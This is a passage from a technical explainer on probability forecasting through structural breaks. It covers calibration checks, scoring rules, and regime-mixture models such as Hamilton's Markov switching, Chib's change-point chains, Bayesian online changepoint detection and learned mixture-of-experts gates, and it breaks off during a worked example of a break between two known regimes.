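# Forecasting through structural breaks with mixtures of regimes: calibration, mixture weights and failure modes

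## Probability forecasts, calibration and structural breaks

A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates a series of observations. For example, inflation may settle at a new average, productivity may start to grow more slowly, or a market may become more volatile and stay that way. Forecasting methods learn from past data, so after a break they are fitted to conditions that no longer hold. One response is a regime mixture, which keeps a description of the series for each of several regimes (stretches of time in which a single set of parameters describes the series) and weights each description by how likely it is to apply now. Such a model is useful only if people can rely on the probabilities it produces as stated, especially just after a break.

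### What a probability forecast is and how to check one

A forecast distribution assigns a probability to every range of values a quantity might take. Its cumulative form, F(y), is the probability that the outcome will be at most y, and the slope of F is the density, f(y). For example, a forecast distribution for next year's inflation, in percent, might be normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. This implies a central 90% interval from about 0.4 to 3.6 and a probability of about 2% that inflation will exceed 4.

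Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so events given a 30% probability should happen about 30% of the time. Calibration is a property of a series of forecasts and their outcomes, so it cannot be judged from a single forecast. The simplest check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. If 172 of 200 outcomes fall inside 90% intervals, coverage is 86%, four percentage points below the intended 90%.

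A forecaster can be calibrated but of little help if their knowledge is vague and their intervals are correspondingly wide. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, therefore pair calibration with sharpness, the concentration of the forecast distributions. One can measure sharpness by the average width of the intervals, without looking at the outcomes. They recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration, so narrower intervals are better only if outcomes still fall inside them as often as the forecaster stated.

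Coverage is checked one interval at a time, but the whole distribution can be checked with the probability integral transform, or PIT. This is F(x), the forecast's cumulative probability at the value x that occurred. Under the inflation forecast above, an outcome of 3 has a PIT of 0.84. If the forecasts are calibrated, PIT values are uniform, meaning they spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their histogram is flat. A U-shaped histogram often means that the forecast distributions are too narrow, a hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means bias. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, proved that if each one-step-ahead forecast equals the true distribution given the past, the PIT values are both uniform and independent of one another, though many evaluations check only that they are uniform.

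Scoring rules combine calibration and sharpness in one number. The log score is log f(x), the logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome x. Higher is better, and its negative, the negative log predictive density, serves as a penalty. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the integral over all y of (F(y) − 1{x ≤ y})², where F is the forecast's cumulative distribution function and 1{x ≤ y} is 1 if x ≤ y and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. The CRPS has the same units as the series and reduces to the absolute error for a single-number forecast. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) explains that both scores are strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score only by stating the distribution they actually believe.

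The log score penalizes large surprises much more heavily than the CRPS does. For a normal forecast with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an outcome of 0 gives a log score of −0.92 and a CRPS of 0.23. An outcome of 5 gives −13.4 and 4.4, and an outcome of 10 gives −50.9 and 9.4. The log penalty grows with the square of the miss and the CRPS roughly in proportion to it, so a handful of bad periods can dominate an average log score. Gneiting and colleagues count this as a lack of robustness, but it is partly an advantage when studying breaks because the bad periods are the ones of interest.

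Forecasts need to be checked on several measures because coverage at a single level can favour the worse model. This happened in a comparison of methods for predicting wind speed two hours ahead at the Stateline wind energy centre, on the border of Oregon and Washington, over 5,136 forecasts in 2003. An autoregressive model, which predicts a series from its own recent values, had almost perfect coverage at the 90% level (90.4%), but its 50% intervals covered 55.6% and its PIT histogram had a hump. A regime-switching model, with separate equations for different atmospheric regimes, had coverage of 88.4% at the 90% level and 51.2% at the 50% level. Its 90% intervals were narrower, averaging 5.31 metres per second against 6.55, and its CRPS was lower, at 0.97 against 1.12.

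### Breaks in mean, variance and trend

*Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012) separates a break in mean from a break in variance with the model y_t = ρy_{t−1} + μ_t + e_t, where ρ sets how much of the last value carries over and e_t is a normal shock with variance σ_t². The series has mean μ_t/(1 − ρ) and variance σ_t²/(1 − ρ²), and either μ_t or σ_t² may jump at some date.

Suppose ρ is 0.5, the shocks have standard deviation 1, and μ jumps from 0 to 1. The long-run mean rises from 0 to 2, but the series approaches it gradually because each value carries over half of the one before. Forecasts from the old equation are then too low by 1, on average, in every period. Their 90% intervals cover about 74% of outcomes, and 39% of the PIT values are above 0.9.

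Suppose instead that μ stays the same and the standard deviation of the shocks jumps from 1 to 3. The central forecast is as good as before, but the stated uncertainty is now too small, so the old 90% intervals cover only about 42% of outcomes. Scoring only point forecasts would not reveal this kind of break. *Evaluation of Joint Density Forecasts of Stock and Bond Returns* (Peñaranda, 2003) describes a real example, in which monthly returns on five-year US government bonds became far more volatile after Paul Volcker's Federal Reserve changed its method of monetary control in October 1979.

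A break in trend changes the rate of growth, so the error from extending the old trend accumulates. If annual growth falls from 3 units to 1, the forecast is 2 units too high after one year and 10 after five. Such breaks are also easy to confuse with a unit root, meaning a series in which shocks never fade and the level wanders. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) reviews tests to tell the two apart, tests for a break at an unknown date and methods for estimating that date, and applies them to US labour productivity.

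After a break of any kind, the series may enter a recurring regime, which the data already contain, or a new regime with no precedent. A forecaster can learn about a recurring regime from past data, but for a new one, those data show at most how much regimes tend to differ from one another.

### Calibration on average and calibration within each regime

Suppose a series is normal with mean 0, and its standard deviation is 1 in calm periods, which make up 80% of the time, and 3 in turbulent periods, which make up the other 20%. A forecaster who knows these proportions but doesn't try to identify the current regime issues the same distribution every day, with the same 90% interval of about ±2.37. That interval covers 98% of outcomes in calm periods and 57% in turbulent ones. The weighted average, 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 57%, is 90%, so the interval's overall coverage matches its stated level.

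The PIT histogram behaves the same way. The table gives the share of PIT values in each tenth of the range. The distribution is symmetric, so each row applies to two bins.

| PIT bin | Calm periods | Turbulent periods | All periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 and 0.9–1, each | 5.2% | 29.4% | 10% |
| 0.1–0.2 and 0.8–0.9, each | 10.6% | 7.5% | 10% |
| 0.2–0.3 and 0.7–0.8, each | 11.2% | 5.0% | 10% |
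| 0.3–0.4 and 0.6–0.7, each | 11.5% | 4.2% | 10% |
| 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.6, each | 11.5% | 3.9% | 10% |

The overall histogram is flat because the errors in the two regimes cancel when pooled in the right proportions. The histogram for the calm regime has a broad hump and low ends, which indicates that the forecast intervals are too wide. In the turbulent regime the intervals are too narrow, and the histogram is a steep U.

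A second forecaster who always knew the regime would give intervals of ±1.64 in calm periods and ±4.93 in turbulent ones, and would cover 90% of outcomes in both. Neither coverage over all periods nor the pooled histogram can distinguish the two forecasters. Their average interval widths are also close, at 4.6 for the informed forecaster and 4.7 for the other. The log score distinguishes them better, averaging about −1.64 for the informed forecaster and −1.79 for the other.

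Gneiting and colleagues showed the same thing in a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds they drew a mean from a standard normal distribution and then an outcome around that mean with variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew the mean each time. A "climatological" forecaster ignored it and always issued the long-run distribution, normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Both had flat PIT histograms, and their 90% intervals covered 90.0% and 90.7% of outcomes. But the climatological forecaster's intervals were wider, averaging 4.65 against 3.29, and its average negative log density was worse, at 1.75 against 1.41. A third forecaster issued mixtures, with half the weight on the correct distribution and half on a copy shifted one unit up or down at random. Every one of its forecasts was wrong, yet its histogram was also flat and its coverage was 90.1%, so a mixture can pass the standard test even when one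 of its components is wrong.

Their stricter notion, complete calibration, requires calibration in every subsequence of the forecasts, including the calm days and the turbulent days. This asks too much of real forecasters unless the subsequences must be chosen using only information available when the forecasts were made. Someone who picks out the turbulent days afterwards, by looking for large movements, can make any honest forecast look overconfident. Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle (2023), in *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions*, use a milder standard, auto-calibration, under which the outcomes should follow a given distribution across all the occasions when a forecaster issued it. The forecaster with the fixed interval meets this standard. Their forecast is correct for anyone who cannot tell calm from turbulence, and it fails only users who can, or who specifically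 need protection in turbulent periods. A regime model should therefore be judged by how close it comes to calibration within each regime, given what could be inferred from the data at the time.

Testing whether PIT values are independent can reveal the problem without labelling the regimes. If turbulent periods last, extreme values cluster. In the example, with long-lasting regimes, the chance of a miss on the day after a miss is about 37% rather than 10%. Diebold and colleagues showed this effect with a simulated series of 8,000 observations whose volatility changed slowly. They estimated the long-run distribution from the first half and used it unchanged as the forecast throughout the second. The PIT histogram was almost flat, but the squared deviations of the PIT values from their mean were strongly correlated over time, which revealed the changes in volatility missing from the forecast.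 Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, criticised most of the literature on interval forecasts for testing only the overall coverage rate, even where the variance of the errors plainly changed.

Forecasts that fail a calibration test overall can pass it within one regime. In *The Performance of SETAR Models*, Boero and Marrocu (2003) forecast daily returns on the euro's effective exchange rate from January 2000 to July 2002, using a model that switches between two equations depending on whether the return four days earlier exceeded a threshold. Over all 638 days, the forecast distributions clearly failed a test of uniform PIT values, mostly because they were too narrow. They also failed on the 446 days in the first regime, but passed on the 192 days in the second, with a p-value of 0.15. The test has less power with 192 observations than with 446, which may explain part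 of the difference.

### Why a long average says little about the weeks after a break

Calm and turbulent periods recur, so with enough data we can assess coverage in each. The period just after a break is short, so poor coverage there has little effect on the overall figure. If coverage is c in normal times and falls to c′ for m periods out of n, overall coverage drops by only (m/n)(c − c′). Suppose 200 quarterly forecasts, spanning fifty years, have 90% coverage except in the ten quarters after a break, when it is 40%. Overall coverage is then 87.5%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's coverage over 200 independent quarters has a standard error of about two percentage points, so 87.5% would not look unusual. Even if all ten intervals after the break missed, overall coverage would still be 85.5%.

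The obvious remedy is to score the post-break quarters separately, but this leaves a small sample. With ten observations, the standard error of the estimated coverage is more than nine percentage points, so true coverage of 75% is hard to distinguish from 90%. One break in one series is therefore seldom enough to judge calibration after breaks. Judging it requires many series, many breaks, or simulations in which the analyst controls the break.

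Rossi and Sekhposyan (2013), in *Conditional Predictive Density Evaluation in the Presence of Instabilities*, test whether PIT values are uniform at each point in time, whereas earlier tests check whether they are uniform on average over the evaluation period. For every candidate date, the statistic combines the departure from uniformity over the whole sample with the difference between the early part and the rest, and the test takes the largest value over all dates. They applied it to probability forecasts of current-year inflation from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, using data from 1968 to 2011. The test rejected uniformity and dated the change to the second quarter of 1979, around the start of Volcker's disinflation. The forecast distributions were substantially better calibrated before that date. Afterwards the forecasters gave far too much probability to extreme inflation.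 The full-sample histogram showed that calibration was poor, but not that it had changed so much. The paper fits a normal curve to the survey's probabilities, which might account for some of the misfit but would not by itself explain the shift in 1979.

### The mixture in one formula

A regime mixture writes the forecast density as a weighted sum:

f_t(y) = w_{1,t} f_1(y) + w_{2,t} f_2(y) + … + w_{K,t} f_K(y)

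Each component f_k is the forecast distribution for regime k. The mixture weight w_{k,t} is the probability that the model assigns to component k at time t. The weights are never negative and sum to one. The gate is the part of the model that computes the weights from recent data or other inputs.

The forecaster with the fixed interval was already using a two-component mixture, with weights fixed at 0.8 and 0.2. If the weights vary, the width of the interval varies too. The 90% interval is ±3.85 with half the weight on the turbulent component and ±4.78 with nine tenths, close to the ±4.93 that is correct when turbulence is certain. If turbulence has begun, even equal weights are a large improvement, because ±3.85 covers 80% of turbulent outcomes, whereas the fixed interval of ±2.37 covers 57%.

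## How regime mixtures represent a break

In the example of calm and turbulent periods, the forecaster knew both components and was unsure only of the weights. A forecaster with real data also has to estimate the components and needs a rule for how one regime changes to another. That rule determines which breaks the forecast allows for. Some models allow only a return to a regime already in the data, some allow only a move to a new one, and some allow no further breaks.

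### Markov switching: a fixed set of regimes

In *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, Hamilton (1989) treated the regime as a hidden variable that moves among a fixed number of states. He found that shifts from positive to negative growth recur over the business cycle in post-war data on US real gross national product, and suggested using these shifts to define recessions objectively. He estimated that a typical recession is associated with a permanent 3% drop in the level of output.

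The model has M regimes, each with its own forecast density f_j. Write s_t for the regime at time t. The transition probability p_ij is the probability that regime j comes next if regime i applies now. For calm and turbulent days the transition matrix might be:

| Regime today | Calm tomorrow | Turbulent tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Turbulent | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Each row sums to one. A regime with staying probability p_ii lasts on average 1/(1 − p_ii) periods, so here calm spells average 20 days and turbulent ones 5. In the long run, 0.20/(0.05 + 0.20), or 80%, of days are calm, the same share as in the earlier example. Tomorrow's regime depends only on today's. Song and Woźniak call this property limited memory in *Markov Switching*.

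Nobody observes the regime, so the forecaster infers it with a recursion, the Hamilton filter. Let Y_t stand for all the data up to time t. The recursion starts from the filtered weights Pr(s_t = i | Y_t), the probability of each regime given those data. The predict step carries them forward one period:

Pr(s_{t+1} = j | Y_t) = Σ_i p_ij Pr(s_t = i | Y_t)

These predicted probabilities are the mixture weights in the forecast of the next observation:

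f(y_{t+1} | Y_t) = Σ_j Pr(s_{t+1} = j | Y_t) f_j(y_{t+1})

When y_{t+1} arrives, the update step applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each predicted weight by the density which that regime's component gave to the outcome, then rescales so that the weights sum to one:

Pr(s_{t+1} = j | Y_{t+1}) = Pr(s_{t+1} = j | Y_t) f_j(y_{t+1}) / Σ_k Pr(s_{t+1} = k | Y_t) f_k(y_{t+1})

The denominator is the forecast density at the outcome, and its logarithm is the log score. Hamilton estimated the parameters by maximum likelihood, which chooses the values with the highest total log score over the sample.

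To forecast further ahead, one repeats the predict step without updating. Krolzig (2000), in *Predicting Markov-Switching Vector Autoregressive Processes*, shows that with two regimes, the gap between a regime's predicted probability and its long-run share shrinks by the factor p_11 + p_22 − 1 each period. In the example this factor is 0.75. If today is certainly turbulent, the probability of turbulence is 80% tomorrow, 45% four days ahead and 23% twelve days ahead. By then the forecast is almost the same as one made without trying to identify the regime. If the factor were zero, regimes would be independent from one day to the next, and knowing today's regime would not help.

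The forecast density is generally not normal even when every component is. It can be skewed, and its width changes with the weights even if all the components have the same variance. Krolzig traces the forecast error to the ordinary shock within a regime, to changes of regime before the forecast date and to uncertainty about the current regime. The mixture accounts for all three. A forecaster who inserts maximum-likelihood estimates into the formula ignores a further source, the error in those estimates, so the intervals tend to be too narrow.

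A model builder also has to choose how a series moves when the regime changes. The series jumps to its new level at once if the regime determines the mean, but approaches it gradually if the regime determines the intercept, as in Hansen's equation.

In every version, the next break can lead only to one of the M regimes. When an outcome fits none of them, the update step still makes the weights sum to one, so the best-fitting component gains weight even if it fits very poorly. The only sign of the problem is a low denominator in the update, which the filter does not carry forward.

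### One-way chains: breaks without return

Krolzig points out that the same framework can describe permanent breaks if most of the transition probabilities are zero. Chib (1998), in *Estimation and comparison of multiple change-point models*, built a change-point model in this way. The hidden state can either stay where it is or move up by one. With four regimes, the transition matrix is:

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
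|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p_1 | 1 − p_1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | p_2 | 1 − p_2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | p_3 | 1 − p_3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The series passes through the regimes in order, never skips one and never goes back. The filter works as before, but the predict step has only two terms, because a series in regime k must have been in regime k or regime k − 1 one period earlier:

Pr(s_t = k | Y_{t−1}) = (1 − p_{k−1}) Pr(s_{t−1} = k − 1 | Y_{t−1}) + p_k Pr(s_{t−1} = k | Y_{t−1})

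Chib's transition matrix saves a great deal of computation. Older methods searched over every possible set of break dates, and four breaks in 200 observations can fall in about 63 million ways. With four regimes, the matrix also has only three free transition probabilities, compared with twelve in a Markov-switching model.

The 1 in the bottom corner of the transition matrix means that the last regime never ends. This is harmless for dating past breaks, but forecasts from the model assign zero probability to another break. Their intervals allow for uncertainty about the current regime's parameters and starting date but not about future breaks, so they are too narrow if breaks are still possible.

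Requiring exactly M regimes in the sample also has a less obvious problem. If the series hasn't reached the last regime by the second-to-last observation, the model must put a break at the end. *Prior Elicitation in Multiple Change-Point Models* (Koop and Potter, 2004) shows that this can put a lot of prior probability on breaks near the end of the sample. The same problem affects a prior that seems neutral, in which the first of two breaks is equally likely at any feasible date and the second is equally likely at any date after the first. With 112 observations, the paper's formula gives a 4.8% prior probability that the second break comes at the last possible date, about five times what it would be if all dates were equally likely. The prior therefore has the most influence on the observations just before the forecast, which matter most for identifying the current regime.

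### Geometric durations and the age of a regime

Hamilton's and Chib's models both give a regime the same probability of ending in every period. If the staying probability is p, a regime lasts exactly d periods with probability p^(d−1)(1 − p), a geometric distribution, and lasts at least d periods with probability p^(d−1). The chance that it ends at age d, given that it has survived that long, is the first of these divided by the second:

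p^(d−1)(1 − p) / p^(d−1) = 1 − p

The age d cancels out. If p is 0.98, regimes last 50 periods on average, but a regime that has already lasted 200 periods has the same 2% chance of ending next period as one that has just begun.

It also follows that short regimes are more likely than long ones, because few regimes survive to a great age. With p at 0.98, a regime has a 2% chance of lasting exactly one period and a 0.74% chance of lasting exactly 50. Koop and Potter consider this too restrictive for many applications. Their 2004 paper, *Forecasting and Estimating Multiple Change-Point Models*, instead gives the duration minus one a Poisson distribution, whose most likely values lie near its mean. If the mean duration is again 50 periods, a regime that reaches age 25 has about a 0.003% chance of ending then, and one that reaches age 50 has about an 11% chance. In their full model, the Poisson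 mean is itself uncertain and varies from regime to regime, which makes durations much less regular than in this example. The model also takes more computation, since the transition probabilities now depend on how long the regime has lasted.

The age of a regime can matter even with geometric durations if the staying probability p is unknown, because a long-lasting regime is evidence that p is high. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, start with a beta(a, b) distribution for p and update it to beta(a + n, b + 1) after n observations from the current regime. If a and b are both 0.5, the estimated chance of a break next period is 12.5% when n is 10 and 1.5% when n is 100. The estimate falls as the regime ages, even though the true chance of a break stays constant.

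### Where the next regime's parameters come from

If a break occurs after the sample ends, the forecaster has no data from the new regime. Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) explain in *The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series* that if the model also treats each regime's parameters as independent of the others, the forecast rests entirely on the prior distribution. Because analysts usually prefer vague priors, this forecast can be extreme. A useful forecast therefore needs some link between old regimes and new ones.

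Pesaran and colleagues supply the link by assuming that the parameters of every regime come from a common distribution, which they estimate from the regimes in the sample. If β_j holds the intercept and autoregressive coefficients of regime j, and σ_j² is its error variance, then

β_j ~ N(b_0, B_0) and 1/σ_j² ~ Gamma(v_0, d_0)

Here b_0 is the typical set of coefficients and B_0 measures how much the coefficients vary between regimes. If past regimes were similar, B_0 is small and the data are very informative about what comes next. The more past regimes differed, the wider the distribution of a new regime's coefficients is.

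They fitted the model to monthly US Treasury bill rates from 1947 to 1997 and found six breaks, which gives seven regimes. In the common distribution, the precision (the inverse of the error variance) has a mean of almost 18 and a standard deviation of about 20, so a new regime could be much calmer or much more volatile than a typical one. But seven regimes are a small sample for estimating how much regimes vary, and the prior has some influence. When they set the prior parameter that governs the spread of the coefficients below 0.5, the coefficients of all the regimes clustered around the common mean. Values of 1 or more gave stable results.

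For forecasting, Pesaran and colleagues replace the 1 in the corner of Chib's matrix with an estimated staying probability and let the chain continue past the end of the sample. The forecast for h periods ahead then averages over everything that could happen in between:

f(y_{T+h} | Y_T) = Pr(no break) × f(y_{T+h} | last regime continues) + Σ_j Pr(one break, at T + j) × f(y_{T+h} | new regime from T + j) + terms for two or more breaks

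The forecast is computed by simulation. If a simulated path has no break, the simulation draws the parameters from what the data imply about the last regime. If the path has a break, it draws new parameters from the distribution common to all regimes. In both cases, it then draws an outcome from the regime in force at the forecast date. The date of the break matters because the series may need time to move to its new level.

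If the current regime and each later one have a 0.98 probability of continuing from one month to the next, the weights twelve months ahead are 78% on no break, 19% on one break and 2% on two or more. Five years ahead they are 30%, 36% and 34%, so most of the weight is on regimes that have not started yet. A model that assumes the current regime will continue puts all its weight on no break at both horizons.

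The number of past breaks is also uncertain, so Pesaran and colleagues fit a separate model for each number and average the forecasts, weighting each by how well the data support its model. For the Treasury bill rates, the model with six breaks received 82% of the weight and the model with seven received 18%.

Koop and Potter link the regimes differently. In their model, the coefficients of a new regime equal those of the last one plus a random change:

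β_j = β_{j−1} + u_j, with u_j ~ N(0, V)

The logarithm of the volatility changes in the same way. They object to the common distribution because it doesn't depend on the order of the regimes. They argue that in a time series, the most recent regimes should have the most influence on the next one.

Suppose inflation averaged 2%, 3% and 7% in three successive regimes. Under the common distribution, the next regime's average is centred near 4%, so inflation is expected to fall back towards its earlier levels. Koop and Potter's prior centres it on 7%. Their forecasts also become more uncertain with each break, because the random changes add up. The standard deviation of the accumulated change is twice as large after four breaks as after one. Under the common distribution, a regime four breaks ahead is no more uncertain than the next one.

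Bauwens and colleagues consider a common-distribution prior sensible where breaks tend to recur, because it makes a regime in the 2000s as likely to resemble the 1950s as any later decade. A random-walk prior suits a series whose regimes drift. The two priors give similar results when the variance of the parameters is large, as it tends to be when there have been few breaks. The data then can't show which prior is right, and neither helps much in predicting where the next break will lead.

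Koop and Potter also let regimes end after the sample does, so they can estimate the number of breaks within the sample, from none to one in every period. When they applied the model to quarterly US GDP growth from 1947 to 2004, allowing only the volatility to change, they found about 40 regimes. These regimes last less than six quarters on average, so the breaks are closer to steps in a gradual drift than to rare events.

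### A probability for every possible time since the last break

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, also assume that each break starts a regime with new parameters, but their hidden variable is the run length r_t, the time since the last break, rather than a regime number. At each step the run length either grows by one or falls to zero. The method therefore needs no limit on the number of regimes, and it can update its forecast as each observation arrives.

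The hazard H(r) is the probability that a run of length r ends now. The method keeps a weight for every possible run length, and each new observation x_t changes the weights as follows:

1. For each run length r, compute π(r), the density that a forecast based only on the last r observations gave to x_t.
2. Multiply the old weight on r by π(r) and by 1 − H(r), and move the result to run length r + 1.
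3. Multiply the old weight on r by π(r) and by H(r), and add up the results over all r. The total goes to run length zero.
4. Divide all the new weights by their sum.

The next forecast is a mixture with one component for each run length. *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) notes that the recursion is essentially the one used for hidden Markov models, the family that includes Hamilton's model. However, the components here are estimates of the same current regime from different amounts of recent data, whereas those in Hamilton's model describe different kinds of regime.

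Components with run lengths near zero are based on little data, so their forecasts are wide. Suppose observations have a standard deviation of 1 around an unknown mean, and the prior for that mean is normal with standard deviation 3. The 90% forecast interval is ±5.2 around its centre at run length zero, ±2.3 after one observation, ±1.8 after five and ±1.66 after fifty. When the weight moves to short run lengths after a break, the combined forecast therefore widens without further adjustment. In rock measurements taken during the drilling of a well, Adams and MacKay saw the forecast variance rise immediately after each detected break.

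They used a constant hazard of 1/λ in all their examples, which implies geometric durations with a mean of λ. For daily returns on the Dow Jones index, they set λ to 250, or about one break per trading year. A constant hazard remains a natural default when the analyst knows nothing about the timing of breaks, and *BLAST* (2025), which adapts the method to streams of images, recommends it for that case.

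With a constant hazard of 1/λ, the total in step 3 is always 1/λ of the sum in step 4, so the weight on run length zero is 1/λ in every period, whatever the data. If λ is 250, 0.4% of each forecast's weight is on a regime that starts with the next observation. This allowance for a future break does not rise when a break is under way. Evidence of a break appears only afterwards, as weight builds up on run lengths of one, two and so on.

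That small component comes from a prior the analyst sets in advance. Unlike the model of Pesaran and colleagues, the basic method does not use earlier regimes to estimate what new ones look like. A well-chosen prior can cover a regime with no precedent in the data. If the prior is too narrow or centred in the wrong place, the first forecasts after a break will be wrong in a way the weights cannot correct.

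The number of components grows with the length of the series. Adams and MacKay suggest limiting it by dropping the tail of run lengths whose total weight is below a small threshold such as 0.0001. The average computation per step then depends on the expected run length rather than the length of the whole series.

### Learned gates

All the models so far derive their weights from an explicit account of how regimes begin and end. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, proposed learning them instead. Their system has several neural networks, or experts, and a separate gating network that weights them. The gate computes a score g_i(x) for each expert from an input x and converts the scores into weights with a function known as the softmax:

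w_i(x) = exp(g_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(g_j(x))

In forecasting, x might be a window of recent values, perhaps with other variables such as the date.

The gate and the experts learn together, by adjusting their parameters to reduce a single error. Earlier systems measured the error of the blended prediction. Each expert then learned to correct whatever the others had left over, and many experts contributed to every case. Jacobs and colleagues wanted the experts to specialise, so they used the error

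E = −log Σ_i w_i(x) exp(−½‖y − o_i(x)‖²)

where y is the correct output and o_i(x) is the prediction of expert i. Apart from a constant, this is the negative log predictive density of a mixture of normal distributions with variance 1.

Under this error, each expert learns from a case in proportion to its share of the credit for it:

w_i exp(−½‖y − o_i‖²) / Σ_j w_j exp(−½‖y − o_j‖²)

This is the update step of Hamilton's filter, with the gate's weight in place of the predicted probability. Suppose two experts have equal weights and squared errors of 2 and 8. The better one gets 95% of the credit and changes about ten times as much as the other. It therefore improves further on similar cases, and the gate learns to send it more of them. In the paper's test, the experts learned to tell four vowels apart in recordings of 75 speakers, and they split the task without a preset division. They needed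 about half as many passes through the data as ordinary networks to reach the same accuracy. Only two or three of the four or eight experts ended up with appreciable weight.

A learned gate and a filter share a formula but handle time differently. Hamilton's filter carries the previous step's weights forward, so evidence builds up over many observations. A basic gate computes its weights from each input separately, so it uses past observations only if the input includes them. *Mixture-of-Experts for Time Series Analysis* (Sun, Kudrat et al., 2026) gives this as a reason why gates designed for images and text transfer badly to time series, where the weights need to follow a shifting distribution.

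Sun and colleagues distinguish dense gates, which give every expert some weight, from sparse gates, which keep only the k highest scores and set the other weights to zero. Sparse gates save computation, but the forecast makes no allowance for the regimes they leave out. Some newer designs have no separate gate. *MoGU* (Aviv, Goldberger and Shavit, 2026) weights each expert by the inverse of the variance it predicts, so the most confident expert gets the most weight.

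A learned gate has no transition matrix and no hazard. It can anticipate a break only if the inputs contain advance signs of one and the training data include similar cases. If a new regime produces inputs unlike any in the training data, the gate still divides the weight among the existing experts, and it may give nearly all of it to one. For example, suppose two experts' scores differ by 2x for an input x, and the training inputs lie between −1 and 1. The favoured expert gets 88% of the weight at x = 1 and 99.995% at x = 5, where there are no training data.

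### Recurring regimes, new regimes and future breaks

The table compares the models in their basic forms.

| Model | Can an earlier regime return? | Can it represent a regime never seen? | Does the forecast allow for a future break? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton | Yes, with the same parameters | No | Yes, but only to a regime in the set |
| Chib | No | Not after the sample ends | No |
| Pesaran and colleagues | Not exactly, but a new regime may resemble any earlier one | Yes, within the spread of past regimes | Yes, for one or more breaks |
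| Koop and Potter | Not exactly, and a new regime most resembles the last | Yes, centred on the last regime | Yes, with a chance that depends on the regime's age |
| Adams and MacKay | No, each regime starts from the prior | Yes, within a prior set in advance | Yes, through the hazard |
| Jacobs and colleagues | Yes, if the inputs resemble earlier ones | No | Only if the inputs give warning |

Hamilton's model is a special case of Pesaran and colleagues' model in which the common distribution has only a few possible values. This restriction helps if regimes repeat, because every visit to a regime adds data on its parameters. Pesaran and colleagues warn that if regimes do not repeat, the restriction makes the parameter estimates inconsistent, meaning that they do not approach the true values however much data one collects.

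A model with fewer regimes than the series has to treat different regimes as visits to the same one. Suppose a series has three long regimes with means of 0, 2 and 3, all with a standard deviation of 1, and a forecaster fits a model with only two. The best fit keeps the first regime separate and merges the other two. If these are equally long, the merged regime has an estimated mean of about 2.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.12. A longer sample only makes the estimate of 2.5 more precise, although no regime had that mean.

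The merged regime's 90% interval runs from 0.66 to 4.34. In the third regime it still covers 90% of outcomes, because the inflated standard deviation makes up for the wrong mean, but nine out of ten misses are above the interval. Just after the break, when a tenth of the merged regime's data comes from the third regime, the estimated mean is 2.1 and coverage is only 79%.

The opposite mistake, treating a recurring regime as new, wastes data but does not bias the estimates in this way. If a calm regime returns after 500 earlier days of data from it, a Markov-switching model can use all 500 as soon as its weights identify the regime. The run-length method has to start again from its prior, so its intervals are wider than necessary for the first several observations and narrow as the new run grows.

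## What the mixture weights say and how fast they move

When an earlier regime returns, a Markov-switching model's forecast relies mostly on the wrong component until the weights shift to the right one. The reliability of its probabilities just after a break therefore depends on how quickly the weights shift and how wide the forecast is in the meantime.

### Three uncertainties

Krolzig attributes forecast error to the ordinary shock and to uncertainty about which regime holds now, whether it will change before the target date, and what each regime's parameters are. Bessec and Bouabdallah (2005), in *What Causes the Forecasting Failure of Markov-Switching Models?*, use the same division to measure where forecast errors come from. The mixture weights in a forecast combine uncertainty about the current regime with the chance of a change, but leave out uncertainty about the parameters.

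A weight near one half can arise because the current regime is unclear or because the forecast looks far enough ahead that the regime may have changed. Suppose there are two regimes, each with a 0.98 probability of continuing at each step, and the filtered weight on the second is 0.59. The one-step forecast also gives the second regime a weight of 0.59, because the current regime is unclear. The 50-step forecast gives it 0.51, and even certainty that the second regime is current would raise that only to 0.56. One more observation that clearly favours the second regime might raise the one-step weight to 0.90, but the 50-step weight only to 0.55.

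A regime's weight measures only how well its component fits recent data compared with the others, so it could be 0.98 even if the data contain only five observations from that regime. A high weight is not evidence that the component is accurate or that the model includes the true regime. The components should reflect uncertainty about the parameters, so they should be wider for regimes with little data.

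### The variance within components and between them

The variance of a mixture has two parts. Write μ_k and σ_k² for the mean and variance of component k, and μ̄ for the mixture's mean, Σ_k w_k μ_k. Then

variance = Σ_k w_k σ_k² + Σ_k w_k (μ_k − μ̄)²

The first sum is the average variance within the components. The second is the variance between them, which comes from differences in their means. For two components with weights w and 1 − w and means that differ by Δ, the second sum is w(1 − w)Δ². It is largest when w is one half and zero when w is 0 or 1. When one component has a weight close to 1, the mixture is therefore hardly wider than that component, even if it belongs to a regime that has just ended.

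### A break between two known regimes

Suppose regimes A and B are both normal with standard deviation 1, with means 0 and 2 respectively, and each continues with probability 0.98 at each step. After a long spell in A, the series moves to B. To show a typical path without noise, let every value equal its regime's mean, so the series is a run of zeros followed by a run of twos.

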